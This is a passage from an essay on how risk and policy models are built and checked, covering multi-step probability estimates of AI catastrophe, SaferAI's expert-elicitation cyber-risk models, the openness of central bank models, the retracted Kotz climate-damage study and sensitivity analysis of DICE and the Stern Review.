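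The estimates for the individual steps are more informative than the totals of 1% and 5%, which don't show where the two sides disagreed. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. They seem to have expected that dangerous AI would be easy to build by accident but that people would catch it in time. Arguing over the steps may not settle much, however. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith wrote that he had not moved far towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions.

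### Hidden correlation

Multiplying six probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose a modeller thinks two views of AI are equally likely. Every step has a probability of 0.9 on the pessimistic view and 0.4 on the optimistic view.

- If she averages first, each step gets 0.65, and 0.65⁶ is about 7.5%.
- If she multiplies first, the pessimistic view gives 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the optimistic view gives 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. The average is about 27%.

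The second answer is right. The steps are correlated because they all depend on which view is true. Once the first step has happened, the pessimistic view has become more likely, so the probability of the second step should rise from 65% to 75%. By the sixth step it should be 89%. People who fill in a form one step at a time can easily forget this adjustment, a mistake forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy.

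Correlation can also make a catastrophe less likely than it seems. Soares thought it more natural to ask how many things must go right for humanity to survive. If there are six dangers and people avoid each with a probability of 0.9 or 0.4, depending on which view is true, the same calculation gives a 27% chance of avoiding them all. A modeller who averaged the two probabilities first would put the chance of disaster at 92% instead of 73%.

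The survey of superforecasters included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Their median answers multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Hidden correlation between the stages may explain part of the gap, though the product of the medians need not match the overall estimate even without it. In Weitzman's analysis, where the spread is uncertain, averaging the inputs also made the extreme outcome look too unlikely.

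### From test scores to expected harm

More recent researchers have tried to connect probabilities like these to something measurable. The nonprofit SaferAI started with a small pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025). Security experts looked at tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity problems. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest an AI could solve and estimated how likely criminals with that AI would be to complete one step of a cyberattack. Professional forecasters put the probability without AI at 25%. The security experts' estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of the time, and ranged from 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

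SaferAI then developed a method for whole scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six stages: choose the scenarios, break each into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests of AI ability, ask experts how higher scores would change each part, and combine the answers. For cyberattacks the calculation is:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

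Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the total more than doubles, to $104 million. A model that covered only the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They discussed their answers and then revised them. A computer drew values from the resulting ranges many times to produce a distribution of total damage. In each run, it took every value from a single expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together and is equivalent to multiplying each expert's estimates before averaging across experts. The method still ignores some connections between factors. For example, more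 people might attempt attacks if attacks succeeded more often, but the model doesn't link the number of attempts to the success rate.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. The researchers approached 43 security experts and recruited nine, who covered only one scenario. That scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, with explanations. For the rest, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

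The scenario that used both human and simulated experts gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated ones. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. The simulated experts were also more certain, and sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI.

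With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to fall in two. The researchers traced the decreases partly to simulated experts who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The other cause was statistical. The estimates without AI had a long upper tail, which the simulated experts often replaced with a narrower range, and this lowered the average.

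Nobody has checked the totals against actual harm. SaferAI tested, among other things, whether the simulated experts' estimates rose with task difficulty and resembled those of human groups, but the simulated and human estimates could agree and both be wrong. The researchers plan to record predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people, and suggest comparing the models with security firms' data on attacks. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because AI and attackers' behaviour are changing at the same time.

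*Scalable Delphi* (2026) mainly evaluates simulated panels rather than applying them to a risk model. It cites research in which language models forecast events almost as accurately as human crowds. Those events had known outcomes, but there is no known outcome against which to check a catastrophe estimate.

### Deciding with uncertain probabilities

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers to help experts identify where they disagree, which is difficult if everyone just calls a risk "significant". Researchers can also test numerical predictions against what happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays the same, its builders have a reason to revise it.

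A rough probability can sometimes be enough for a decision too. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about a year of world output, and a $10 billion safety programme would halve its probability. The programme is worth the money if the probability without it is above 0.02%. Carlsmith, the superforecasters and Kokotajlo would all approve it, and only Thorstad would not. The spread of estimates matters much more for an expensive policy. A restriction on AI that also halved the risk but cost $5 trillion would need a probability above 10%. Kokotajlo would approve it and the superforecasters would not, while Carlsmith would have rejected it in 2021 and approved it in 2022.

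The argument against these estimates is that people rarely use them this carefully. A figure of 5% looks like a measurement, and it is easy to repeat without its six inputs. Errors also compound. If someone sets the probability of each of the six steps a fifth too high, the final estimate is about three times too high. The choice of steps can matter as much as the probabilities, and people who disagree can each produce a respectable calculation that supports the view they already held. Pindyck made much the same criticism of integrated assessment models, and his own alternative is open to it too.

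On balance, these estimates are useful to readers who can see the steps behind them and compare the total with the threshold for a particular decision. A single figure on its own probably misleads more than it informs, because thoughtful people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of millions.

### What to state with the estimate

Readers need to know who gave the estimates and who declined. SaferAI disclosed that it invited 20 experts to its pilot and that seven answered every question, and it published the individual estimates without names. The choice of respondents can change the result several-fold. In a forecasting tournament on existential risks, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups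 differed more on AI than on any other risk and that few people changed their minds. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so a panel's answers may partly reflect its members' general outlook.

Estimates also depend on the exact wording of the question. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave his first step an 80% chance by 2070, but gave "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, only a 40% chance by the same year. A reader who treated the two as equivalent would get the probability of the first step wrong by a factor of two. In SaferAI's pilot, the researchers had to exclude two experts who had misunderstood the question. A report should therefore print each question in full, with its deadline and definitions.

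Modellers should also say whether each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and publish each expert's complete set of answers. Readers could then multiply each expert's probabilities together before averaging the results across experts. If only the average for each step is available, readers can't tell whether the overall probability is 7.5% or 27%. Modellers can publish this information without revealing how an attack works.

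Finally, a chain of steps covers only one route to disaster. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, put Carlsmith's route at 30% and existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35% to 40%. SaferAI's method allows for causes that nobody has modelled, but the researchers set their contribution to zero for simplicity. They also left out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, which could make their estimates too high. Modellers can't list every omission, but they can label the total as the probability of one route and say whether the known omissions would raise or lower it.

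## Publishing code, equations and data

Anyone can check Carlsmith's estimate by multiplying six numbers. Most policy models are much too big to check by hand, so outsiders need the modellers' files. Governments have released such files on and off for decades, and there is a record of what outsiders did with them and what they missed.

### Openness in Britain

When the UK Treasury still controlled interest rates as well as taxes, outsiders could use its model of the economy, and one member of parliament, Jeremy Bray, used it heavily. A panel of leading academic economists examined the Treasury's work on the model, and a research unit called the Macromodelling Bureau continuously discussed how the main British models behaved. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis recalled this on his blog, Mainly Macro, because he thought the Bank of England, which now sets interest rates, had become much more closed.

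The Bank of England's record is uneven. In the early 2000s, it launched a model called BEQM at a one-day conference. Many academics came, and Wren-Lewis remembered their frustration at how little detail they got. Yet Araujo recounts that in 2006, two researchers scored central banks on transparency and gave full marks for economic openness only to the Bank of England and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. They singled out the Bank of England for its extensive documentation, which included the computer code for its model.

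Then the Bank switched to a new model, COMPASS. Dave Stockton, a former research director at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2012, when staff had been using COMPASS for nearly a year. He found that interested outsiders had "little to no understanding" of it. As far as Wren-Lewis could discover, the Bank had published only a footnote to a speech, describing COMPASS as a model of 16 variables, similar to those of other central banks. The Bank later released some details. Its reputation from 2006 would have been a poor guide to its 2012 model, so a reader has to check whether an institution has published its current model.

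### What the Fed's files revealed

When the Federal Reserve put its FRB/US model online in 2014, John Taylor of Stanford University welcomed the release in Economics One's *Transparency for Policy Wonks*. His students had tried and failed to reproduce the model's results using earlier or simplified versions in a public database. With the official files, outsiders could examine work that had influenced policy. Taylor's example was a set of evaluations of the Taylor rule, his own formula for setting interest rates. Janet Yellen had cited those evaluations in speeches shortly before she became the Fed's chair.

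The release also showed how the Fed's staff solved the equations. If people in a model foresee the future correctly, their spending today depends on next year's income, which depends on today's spending. A computer can handle this by guessing a path for the economy, solving the model, replacing the guess with the result and repeating until the two agree. EViews, the commercial program the Fed used, has a built-in version of this procedure, but the staff had been using a different one. Taylor thought this was important because solution methods sometimes give different answers. A researcher could have copied every FRB/US equation correctly and still got different results from the Fed.

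Wren-Lewis was more interested in what type of model COMPASS was. It is a DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, a type popular with academics, in which every equation must follow from assumptions about how households and firms make choices. FRB/US mixes theory with statistical relationships. In a later post on Mainly Macro, he illustrated the difference with the way households value future income.

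Suppose the government cuts a family's taxes by $1,000 this year, borrows the money at 2% interest and raises the family's taxes by $1,219 in ten years to repay the debt. If the family discounts its future income at 2%, the two changes cancel out and it spends nothing extra. If it discounts at 10%, the later tax is equivalent to only $470 today, so the family feels $530 richer and spends some of it. Wren-Lewis cited evidence that people spend about a third or more of a windfall, which fits the second case better. The Fed's documentation explains that FRB/US discounts future wages at a much higher rate than income from wealth, because people can't insure themselves against losing their wages. DSGE modellers typically leave out this higher rate because it is hard to derive from their assumptions. An official asking whether a tax cut would raise spending therefore needs to know which kind of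 model produced the answer.

Economists have since used FRB/US for questions of their own. Blanchard and Summers, for instance, simulated the US economy under a neutral fiscal policy in 2020.

In 2001 Alan Blinder and colleagues argued that central banks would inform people better with "well-chosen words supplemented by a few key numbers" than with pages of equations. They were probably right about most readers, and few people will ever run the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model. But readers who can't run a model have to rely on someone who can to check whether the words describe it accurately.

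### Araujo's 18 criteria

Araujo assessed 19 models from central banks, finance ministries and other official bodies as of September 2023. He did not judge the models' quality, and when he was unsure whether one met a criterion, he gave it the benefit of the doubt. The first nine criteria below are his core ones and cover what an outsider needs to find, understand and run a model. The other nine cover what helps people keep using and improving it. The last column totals his scores.

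| Criterion | What it asks for | Models that met it, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | A visible place on the institution's website or a code repository | 18 |
| Free access | Code that anyone can download without registering | 19 |
| Academic description | A paper describing the whole model | 17 |
| Code documentation | An explanation of the parts that users handle | 18 |
| Input documentation | The data's sources, formats and adjustments | 14 |
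| Output documentation | A description of the results the model produces | 12 |
| End-to-end execution | Files and instructions that let a user run the whole model | 19 |
| Instructions | A guide to reproducing results or using other data | 13 |
| Requirements | The software and hardware needed | 14 |
| Free software | A programming language that costs nothing | 10 |
| Choice of system | Code that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux | 10 |
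| Tests | Checks that the code still works after a change | 2 |
| Version label | A statement of which version this is | 9 |
| Past versions | Older versions on the same site | 9 |
| Contact | A way to reach the people who maintain the code | 11 |
| Outside changes | A way for users to propose changes | 8 |
| Contribution guidelines | Rules for people who propose changes | 1 |
| Licence | Explicit permission to use and adapt the code | 11 |

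The perfect score for free access means little, because Araujo only included models with public code. Central banks in Brazil, Belgium and Norway had documented their models well but did not seem to have released the code. No Bank of England model was included either. The British model belonged to the Treasury and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official budget forecaster. It met 7 of the 18 criteria, the fewest of any model, although the Treasury had once been very open.

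The European Central Bank's BEAR and one of the New York Fed's models met the most criteria, with 17 each. FRB/US met 10. It had gained a version in Python, a free programming language, so users no longer had to buy EViews. But Araujo gave it no credit for a licence, a contact, a version label or past versions. An economist who repeated Blanchard and Summers' simulation and got a different answer might not have known whether she had made a mistake or the Fed had changed the model.

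The scarcity of tests is probably the most serious gap. Araujo warns of silent errors, in which a program runs normally but produces nonsense because the data were not in the form it expected. If a program expects growth of 3% as the number 3 and someone enters 0.03, it may run perfectly well and forecast stagnation. A test could compare the result for a known input with the correct answer and stop the program if they differed. (Araujo's own survey contains a small slip. His text credits one New York Fed model with tests and his table credits another, which a reader can spot because he printed every score.)

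Few institutions made it easy for outsiders to help. Araujo acknowledges that not many people know enough about both central bank models and programming to improve the code. To limit the burden on staff, he suggests that a bank could say in advance that it might not reply, or provide a public forum where users could answer each other's questions. A code-hosting site such as GitHub provides a forum, version labels, past versions and a way to propose changes. Seven of the 19 models met all four criteria on versions, contact and outside changes, and six, including FRB/US, met none. This difference may have more to do with where institutions put their files than with how much they wanted to disclose.

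Eight models had no licence, an omission that is easy to overlook. Putting code online does not by itself give others permission to copy and adapt it, so a cautious university or bank might not use it.

### When the data are not for sharing

The Reserve Bank of Australia has a partial solution for modellers who can't publish all their data. Its model, MARTIN, uses some data series that commercial suppliers own, so the bank publishes simulated numbers in their place and specifies which series are simulated. Outsiders can run all the code and see what each input should look like, but they can't reproduce the bank's actual results. Araujo praised the practice, though he gave MARTIN no credit for documenting its input data.

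The economists Gross and Leigh adapted MARTIN to use only public data. They re-estimated it with data up to 2019 and used it to work out how interest rates, inflation, unemployment and wages might otherwise have developed.

The same technique could help with the evidence on research speed that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. If METR released its calculations with simulated staffing and compute figures, outsiders could check the method for mistakes. They still couldn't tell whether AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7.

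### One country's faulty figures

Climate economists recently faced a much harder test of open data. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) used records from more than 1,600 regions over 40 years to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. They projected that world income would be 19% lower within 26 years than it would have been without further climate change, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. Under high emissions, the projected loss in 2100 was about 62%, roughly three times earlier estimates.

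A reviewer for Nature wrote, "purely subjectively, I have a hard time in believing the results", but later approved the paper. Nature published it in April 2024 and, three months later, corrected some rows that gave decimals instead of percentage points.

In November 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, built the paper's damage function into its long-term climate scenarios. Banks and their supervisors use these scenarios to study how warming might affect them. The new function covered more kinds of weather than the old one. It also assumed that a shock slows growth for a limited number of years, which is a middle position on whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses from long-run warming had "significantly increased" as a result.

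Solomon Hsiang, an economist at Stanford, and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the problem when they tried to replicate the paper's results, according to GPS Daily's *Major climate GDP study under review after facing challenge*. They reran the analysis with one country removed at a time, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. Most removals hardly changed the results, but removing Uzbekistan cut the loss in 2100 from 62% to 23% and the loss in 2050 from 19% to 6%.

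In the paper's data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures for the past 40 years range from a 0.2% fall to 7.7% growth. In *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where the study's authors work, attributes the fall in 2000 to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that allow for differences in prices, and the figures from 2000 onwards came from another source. If the earlier figures are ten times too high, output appears to fall by 90% in the year the source changes. PIK's explanation does not cover the regional swings in 2010.

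Bad data from one small economy can greatly distort a result based on 1,600 regions. Suppose a researcher has growth figures for 1,000 hot years in various regions, and growth was really 3% in all of them, the same as in cooler years. If ten of the figures wrongly show a 90% fall, average growth in hot years drops to 2.07%, and heat appears to reduce growth by almost a percentage point. Over 75 years, this error alone would cut projected output by about half. Kotz and colleagues used a more elaborate method, but it was evidently vulnerable to the same kind of error.

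Christof Schötz, another researcher at PIK, made a separate criticism the following week. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so they don't count as independent evidence. If regions moved in perfect step in groups of ten, 1,600 of them would provide only as much evidence as 160 independent ones, and the true margin of error would be about three times the calculated one. Schötz argued that the results were not statistically significant once he corrected for this.

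### The revision and the retraction

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, and added a term to separate long-run economic trends from the effects of climate. They also allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their revised estimate for mid-century was 17%, close to the original 19%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. According to The Independent, the chance that climate damage would cost more than building resilience fell from 99% to 91%.

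Hsiang was not persuaded, and told the Washington Post that scientists shouldn't alter a study's design to reach the result they hoped for. PIK replied that each change responded to something the critics had raised. Both sides' corrections are open to dispute. Dropping Uzbekistan throws away good data along with the bad, and adding a trend term after seeing the results lets researchers choose, even unconsciously, the version they prefer. PIK also reports that removing Uzbekistan from the revised analysis gives an estimate within the main range of uncertainty. This isn't very reassuring, because that range runs from 6% to 31% and the critics' own figure was 6%.

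PIK's summary gives only the combined effect of correcting the Uzbek data and adding the new controls. A sceptical reader can find the effect of the correction alone by running the original method on the corrected data, because Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2025) posted the files and instructions as version 5 of *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"*.

Nature retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, with the authors' agreement. The changes were "too substantial for a correction", according to the notice quoted by Retraction Watch (2025). Schötz said the revision had not resolved his objection, because even distant regions can move together if they belong to the same economic zone. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the institute and the authors took full responsibility for the original oversight and said they would submit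 a new version for peer review.

### What happened to the scenarios

The NGFS had put a warning on its website in August 2025. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to keep it in mind when applying the affected scenarios, but did not withdraw those scenarios. It promised an updated method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on them.

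The NGFS was at least able to tell users which results to distrust, in a cover note, NGFS (2025), that lists them by model and type of damage. For example, scenarios that include physical damage from long-run warming are affected, but the short-term scenarios and most scenarios that cover only the costs of moving away from fossil fuels are not. A bank that had used only unaffected figures could keep using them. Takeoff modellers who use Epoch AI's data could keep a similar list, so that they would know which of their results to recalculate if Epoch AI found an error.

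The argument over the damage function continued in 2026. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defended the original study's approach and reported that the institute's own estimates, from different data, had the same sign and order of magnitude. This agreement supports the view that warming will do serious economic harm, but it isn't precise enough to choose between 6% and 17%. The institute expected revising the paper to take time.

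It also described a new criticism, which Hopper published on the website of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for US banks. Kotz and colleagues added up the effects of a weather shock over several years. Hopper argued that they had probably exaggerated the total by holding the effect constant when it should have faded. Suppose a hot year lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points. If the effect stays the same for ten years, the total is 2 points, but if it halves every year, the total is 0.4. Correcting the Uzbek data doesn't settle this dispute, which is about the model's functional form.

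Open data let outsiders find the error, but only after almost 16 months, and by then central banks had been using the damage function for nine months. The authors or the NGFS could have caught it sooner with a simple check. A program that stopped whenever a region's output changed by more than half in a year would have stopped at Uzbekistan. It would also have stopped at entries reflecting real wars and collapses, which somebody could then have reviewed and approved. EDHEC's authors point out that much research in climate finance is proprietary. If a commercial model contained a similar mistake, nobody outside the company could look for it by removing one country at a time.

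### Scoring GATE

The AI models are less well documented than the best official models, though some of their builders have done more than most central banks to respond to outsiders. The table compares what Epoch AI provides for GATE with Araujo's criteria.

| Criteria | What Epoch AI provides for GATE |
|---|---|
| Easy to find, free access | A public website that runs the model |
| Academic description | A technical paper |
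| Documentation of inputs | A short description of each parameter, with reasons for the values in the paper |
| Instructions | Advice on interpreting results and spotting errors |
| Free software, choice of system | A web browser is enough |
| Contact | An email address for questions and bug reports |
| Downloadable code, tests, version label, past versions, licence, contribution guidelines | The website's documentation mentions none |

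If running the model on a website counts as access, GATE meets about 10 of the 18 criteria, the same number as FRB/US. If the criteria require files that an outsider can download and change, GATE meets about 5 and, judged only by the documentation on its website, would not have qualified for Araujo's list. GATE users can ask Epoch AI questions but can't inspect the model, while outsiders can inspect FRB/US but may not know which version they have or whom to ask about it.

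The AI Futures Project published the code for its AI 2027 timelines model and has since done best on the criteria for versions and outside contributions. Its members have corrected mistakes that outsiders found, and they have explained later changes in dated updates, so readers can see why a forecast moved. A list of changes does not fully replace an archive of past versions, because rerunning an old forecast requires the old code and parameter values.

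### A web page or the code

GATE's website suits someone who has ten minutes and can't program. A minister's adviser could make the planner more patient, see automation arrive earlier and realise that the date depends partly on time preference. She could also learn this from the code, but she would have to install the software, find the parameter and know that it was worth changing.

But visitors to a website can change only what its designers allow. With GATE's code, a programmer could let only some displaced workers change tasks, which the website doesn't allow. She could also replace the research equation with one in which better AI researchers make faster progress for the same money. That would address Greenblatt's complaint, which no combination of the website's settings seemed to do.

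A web page can also hide errors in the calculation. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results become unreliable for some parameter values because the program fails to find the planner's best plan. It advises users to change a surprising setting slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. If a 1% change in one parameter moved full automation from 2035 to 2060, the program might have failed. But a model can really be that sensitive, as the accelerating curve in AI 2027 was to the rate at which doublings got faster. A user of the website can't easily tell which explanation is right, but someone with the code could start the search from several different points and check whether it always reached the same plan.

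Outsiders can find some mistakes only when they have both the code and a written description of it. By comparing the two, titotal noticed the hand-entered date in the AI 2027 model. He also needed the code to run the model backward, which exposed its averaging error. Visitors to an interactive page could have moved every slider without discovering either problem, unless the page also showed the model's output for past dates.

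Modellers can offer both a web page and the code with little extra work if the page runs the published code and displays its version number. Without that number, a journalist who quotes a date from an interactive model in March may find a different one in June and not know why. Modellers could also publish one worked example, with every input and the correct output, and rerun it automatically after each code change. Only two of Araujo's 19 official models had automatic tests of any kind, so an AI group that did this would be ahead of most central banks.

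## Sensitivity analysis

Outsiders who have a model's code can change its inputs and see how the result changes. That is how a Reddit user showed that the starting time horizon hardly affected the AI 2027 forecast, and how critics found that a global estimate of climate damage depended largely on a single country. Each of those tests changed only one thing, but most policy models have dozens of inputs, and some matter only in combination.

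Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which traces that uncertainty to particular inputs. Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" for both. A forecaster who reports only that full automation will arrive between 2028 and 2049 has done an uncertainty analysis, but her readers can't tell which of her assumptions account for most of that range.

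### One input at a time

In the simplest and most common method, the modeller sets every input to her best guess, changes one to a low value and then a high one, resets it, and repeats this for each of the other inputs. This takes little computation, and any change in the result must come from the input she changed.

It can also fail completely. Suppose a model's output, Y, is the product of two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which can each range from −1 to 1. The midpoint of each range is 0.

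| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

A modeller who changes one input at a time sees only the top three rows and concludes that neither input has any effect. But the two inputs fully determine the output, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The effect of one input depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

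Testing one input at a time leaves more combinations untested as the number of inputs grows. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. The tests reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies on or inside the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere takes up about half of the cube. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses this geometry to show how inefficient the method becomes as inputs are added.

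| Inputs | Runs in a one-at-a-time test | Corners, none of them tested | Share of the space inside the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 79% |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 52% |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 | 0.25% |
| 33, as in the AI Futures Model | 67 | 8.6 billion | 2 parts in 10 quadrillion |

The geometric argument against one-at-a-time tests is a little weaker than it seems, because no method can fill a space with 33 dimensions. Even 10,000 random runs would miss nearly all of the 8.6 billion corners. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, one-at-a-time tests are good enough, because their results can be used to predict what happens at the corners. But a modeller who uses only those tests can't tell whether the effects add up.

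Few modellers seem to check whether their inputs interact. Saltelli's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) estimates that about 96% of analyses in 2014 had this flaw. "Wrong" is too harsh for analyses of models that were nearly additive. *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 1,000 papers in environmental and climate journals and found mostly one-at-a-time tests and no use of methods that vary all the inputs together.

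### All inputs together

The alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which modellers give every input a range and a probability distribution, then run the model thousands of times, drawing a new random value for each input every time. In the two-input example, this would show that the output varies. A graph of Y against X₁ would look like a bow tie, with no spread where X₁ is 0 and a wide spread at either end, although the average of Y would be zero at every value of X₁.

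Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers avoid this. Odd combinations of inputs are more likely to make a program crash or malfunction, which is a nuisance but also helps to find errors. An honestly run simulation can also produce an embarrassingly wide range of results, perhaps from large gains to large losses, and this may tempt modellers to "massage" the input ranges until the output looks more useful.

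A Monte Carlo simulation alone is still only an uncertainty analysis. To find out which inputs are responsible, analysts divide up the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from its mean. The first-order index of X₁ is:

S₁ = Var(E[Y | X₁]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X₁] is the average output when X₁ is fixed and all the other inputs vary. The index S₁ measures how much this average changes as X₁ varies across its range. It is also the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if we knew the true value of X₁.

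The total index of X₁ is:

T₁ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X₁)] / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X₁ is the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every input except X₁. It covers the effect of X₁ alone plus every interaction that involves X₁. Reed (2012), in *Sobols Method and the Dice Model*, gives an example with three parameters, in which the total index for one parameter leaves out only the variance that the other two produce, separately or together.

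In the two-input example, if X₁ is fixed at 0.8, the output is 0.8 times X₂, which averages zero. The average is also zero for every other value of X₁, so S₁ is 0. If X₂ is fixed instead, the remaining variance is X₂² times the variance of X₁, or X₂²/3. Since X₂² averages 1/3, the remaining variance averages 1/9, which is the entire variance of Y, so T₁ is 1. A reader who saw only the first-order indices would dismiss both inputs, but the total indices show that each is essential.

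The indices depend on the input ranges as well as the equation. If each input runs from 0 to 1 instead, the same product gives very different indices.

| Range of each input | First-order index of each | Share due to interaction | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 43% | 14% | 57% |

(The total indices add up to more than 100% because both inputs get credit for the interaction.)

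### The argument over the Stern Review

The Stern Review estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of a permanent 5–20% loss in consumption per person (*Some Economics of ‘Dangerous’ Climate Change*). Economists tested this result as soon as it came out. Quiggin (2006) wrote in *Sensitivity analysis* that varying the inputs quickly showed the rate of time preference to be the crucial one. Stern's team and its critics then exchanged several rounds of tests.

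In 2010 Saltelli and Béatrice D'Hombres reviewed the exchange in "Sensitivity analysis didn't help". Both sides had changed one input at a time in their tests. According to *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014), Saltelli and D'Hombres concluded that this was why the tests had not helped the economists support their claims.

The discounting figures for $1 trillion of damage a century from now show how such tests can mislead. On Stern's parameters, the damage is worth $138 billion today, and raising his rate of time preference to Nordhaus's 1.5%, with nothing else changed, removes $106 billion of that. On Nordhaus's parameters, the damage is worth $4.7 billion, and lowering his rate to zero adds only $15 billion. Counting in dollars, one economist could therefore correctly report that time preference makes an enormous difference and another that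 it makes a modest one, because they started from different parameters. As a ratio, the change is roughly fourfold in both cases.

### Fifty-one inputs in DICE

Nordhaus had tested DICE himself in 2008. He chose eight inputs he considered important and moved each by one to six standard deviations from his best guess. Anderson and colleagues reprinted his results. The figures below are for two of the inputs, in dollars per ton of carbon (not carbon dioxide).

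| Distance from best guess | Social cost if only productivity growth changes | Social cost if only climate sensitivity changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $28.10 | $28.10 |
| 1 standard deviation | $36.07 | $38.07 |
| 2 standard deviations | $48.08 | $46.44 |
| 3 standard deviations | $51.21 | $53.49 |

Which input matters more depends on how far the tester moves them, and their ranking changes twice in three steps. Moving productivity growth by four standard deviations multiplied projected emissions by more than five, but moving it by six raised them by only 29%. A tester who tried only the most extreme value would have badly underestimated that input's effect.

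Anderson and colleagues then varied Nordhaus's eight inputs together, using his own distributions. Interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in emissions in 2105. Tests that vary one input at a time cannot detect these interactions. One of the strongest was between climate sensitivity and the size of the damage function, which makes sense because even a steep damage function produces little damage if the planet hardly warms.

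For their main experiment, they ran DICE 10,000 times, drawing each of its 51 inputs uniformly at random from within 10% of its standard value. They ranked the inputs by how far, on average, fixing each one shifted the whole distribution of results. Unlike the variance, this measure gives the same ranking whether results are in dollars or in logarithms of dollars.

| Output | Most influential inputs |
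|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon, 2005 | Elasticity of capital, then the damage exponent |
| Global emissions, 2105 | Damage exponent, then emissions per unit of output |
| Temperature, 2105 | Initial productivity, then climate sensitivity |
| Best carbon tax, 2015 | Damage exponent, then elasticity of capital |
| Welfare of all generations | η, by a wide margin |

The damage exponent is the power to which DICE raises temperature in its damage function, normally 2. The elasticity of capital is the percentage by which output grows when the stock of machines and buildings grows by 1%. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs was the most influential for any output. Anderson and colleagues note that modellers commonly test the inputs they regard as speculative and take as given those that economists have estimated from data, such as the elasticity of capital. In DICE, both kinds proved influential.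 AI modellers could easily make the same mistake by not testing the inputs they label "measured".

However, the design has a weakness, because varying every input by 10% treats them all as equally uncertain. DICE's rate of time preference is 1.5%, so the experiment covered values from 1.35% to 1.65%, far from Stern's value of about zero. Time preference was not among the five most influential inputs for the social cost of carbon, but the experiment did not include the values that economists were arguing about. Anderson and colleagues called the width arbitrary and got consistent results with 5% and 20%, but even a 20% variation lowers the rate only to 1.2%. They meant the exercise as a first screening to decide which inputs deserve more research, and it is better suited to that than to settling which disputes matter.

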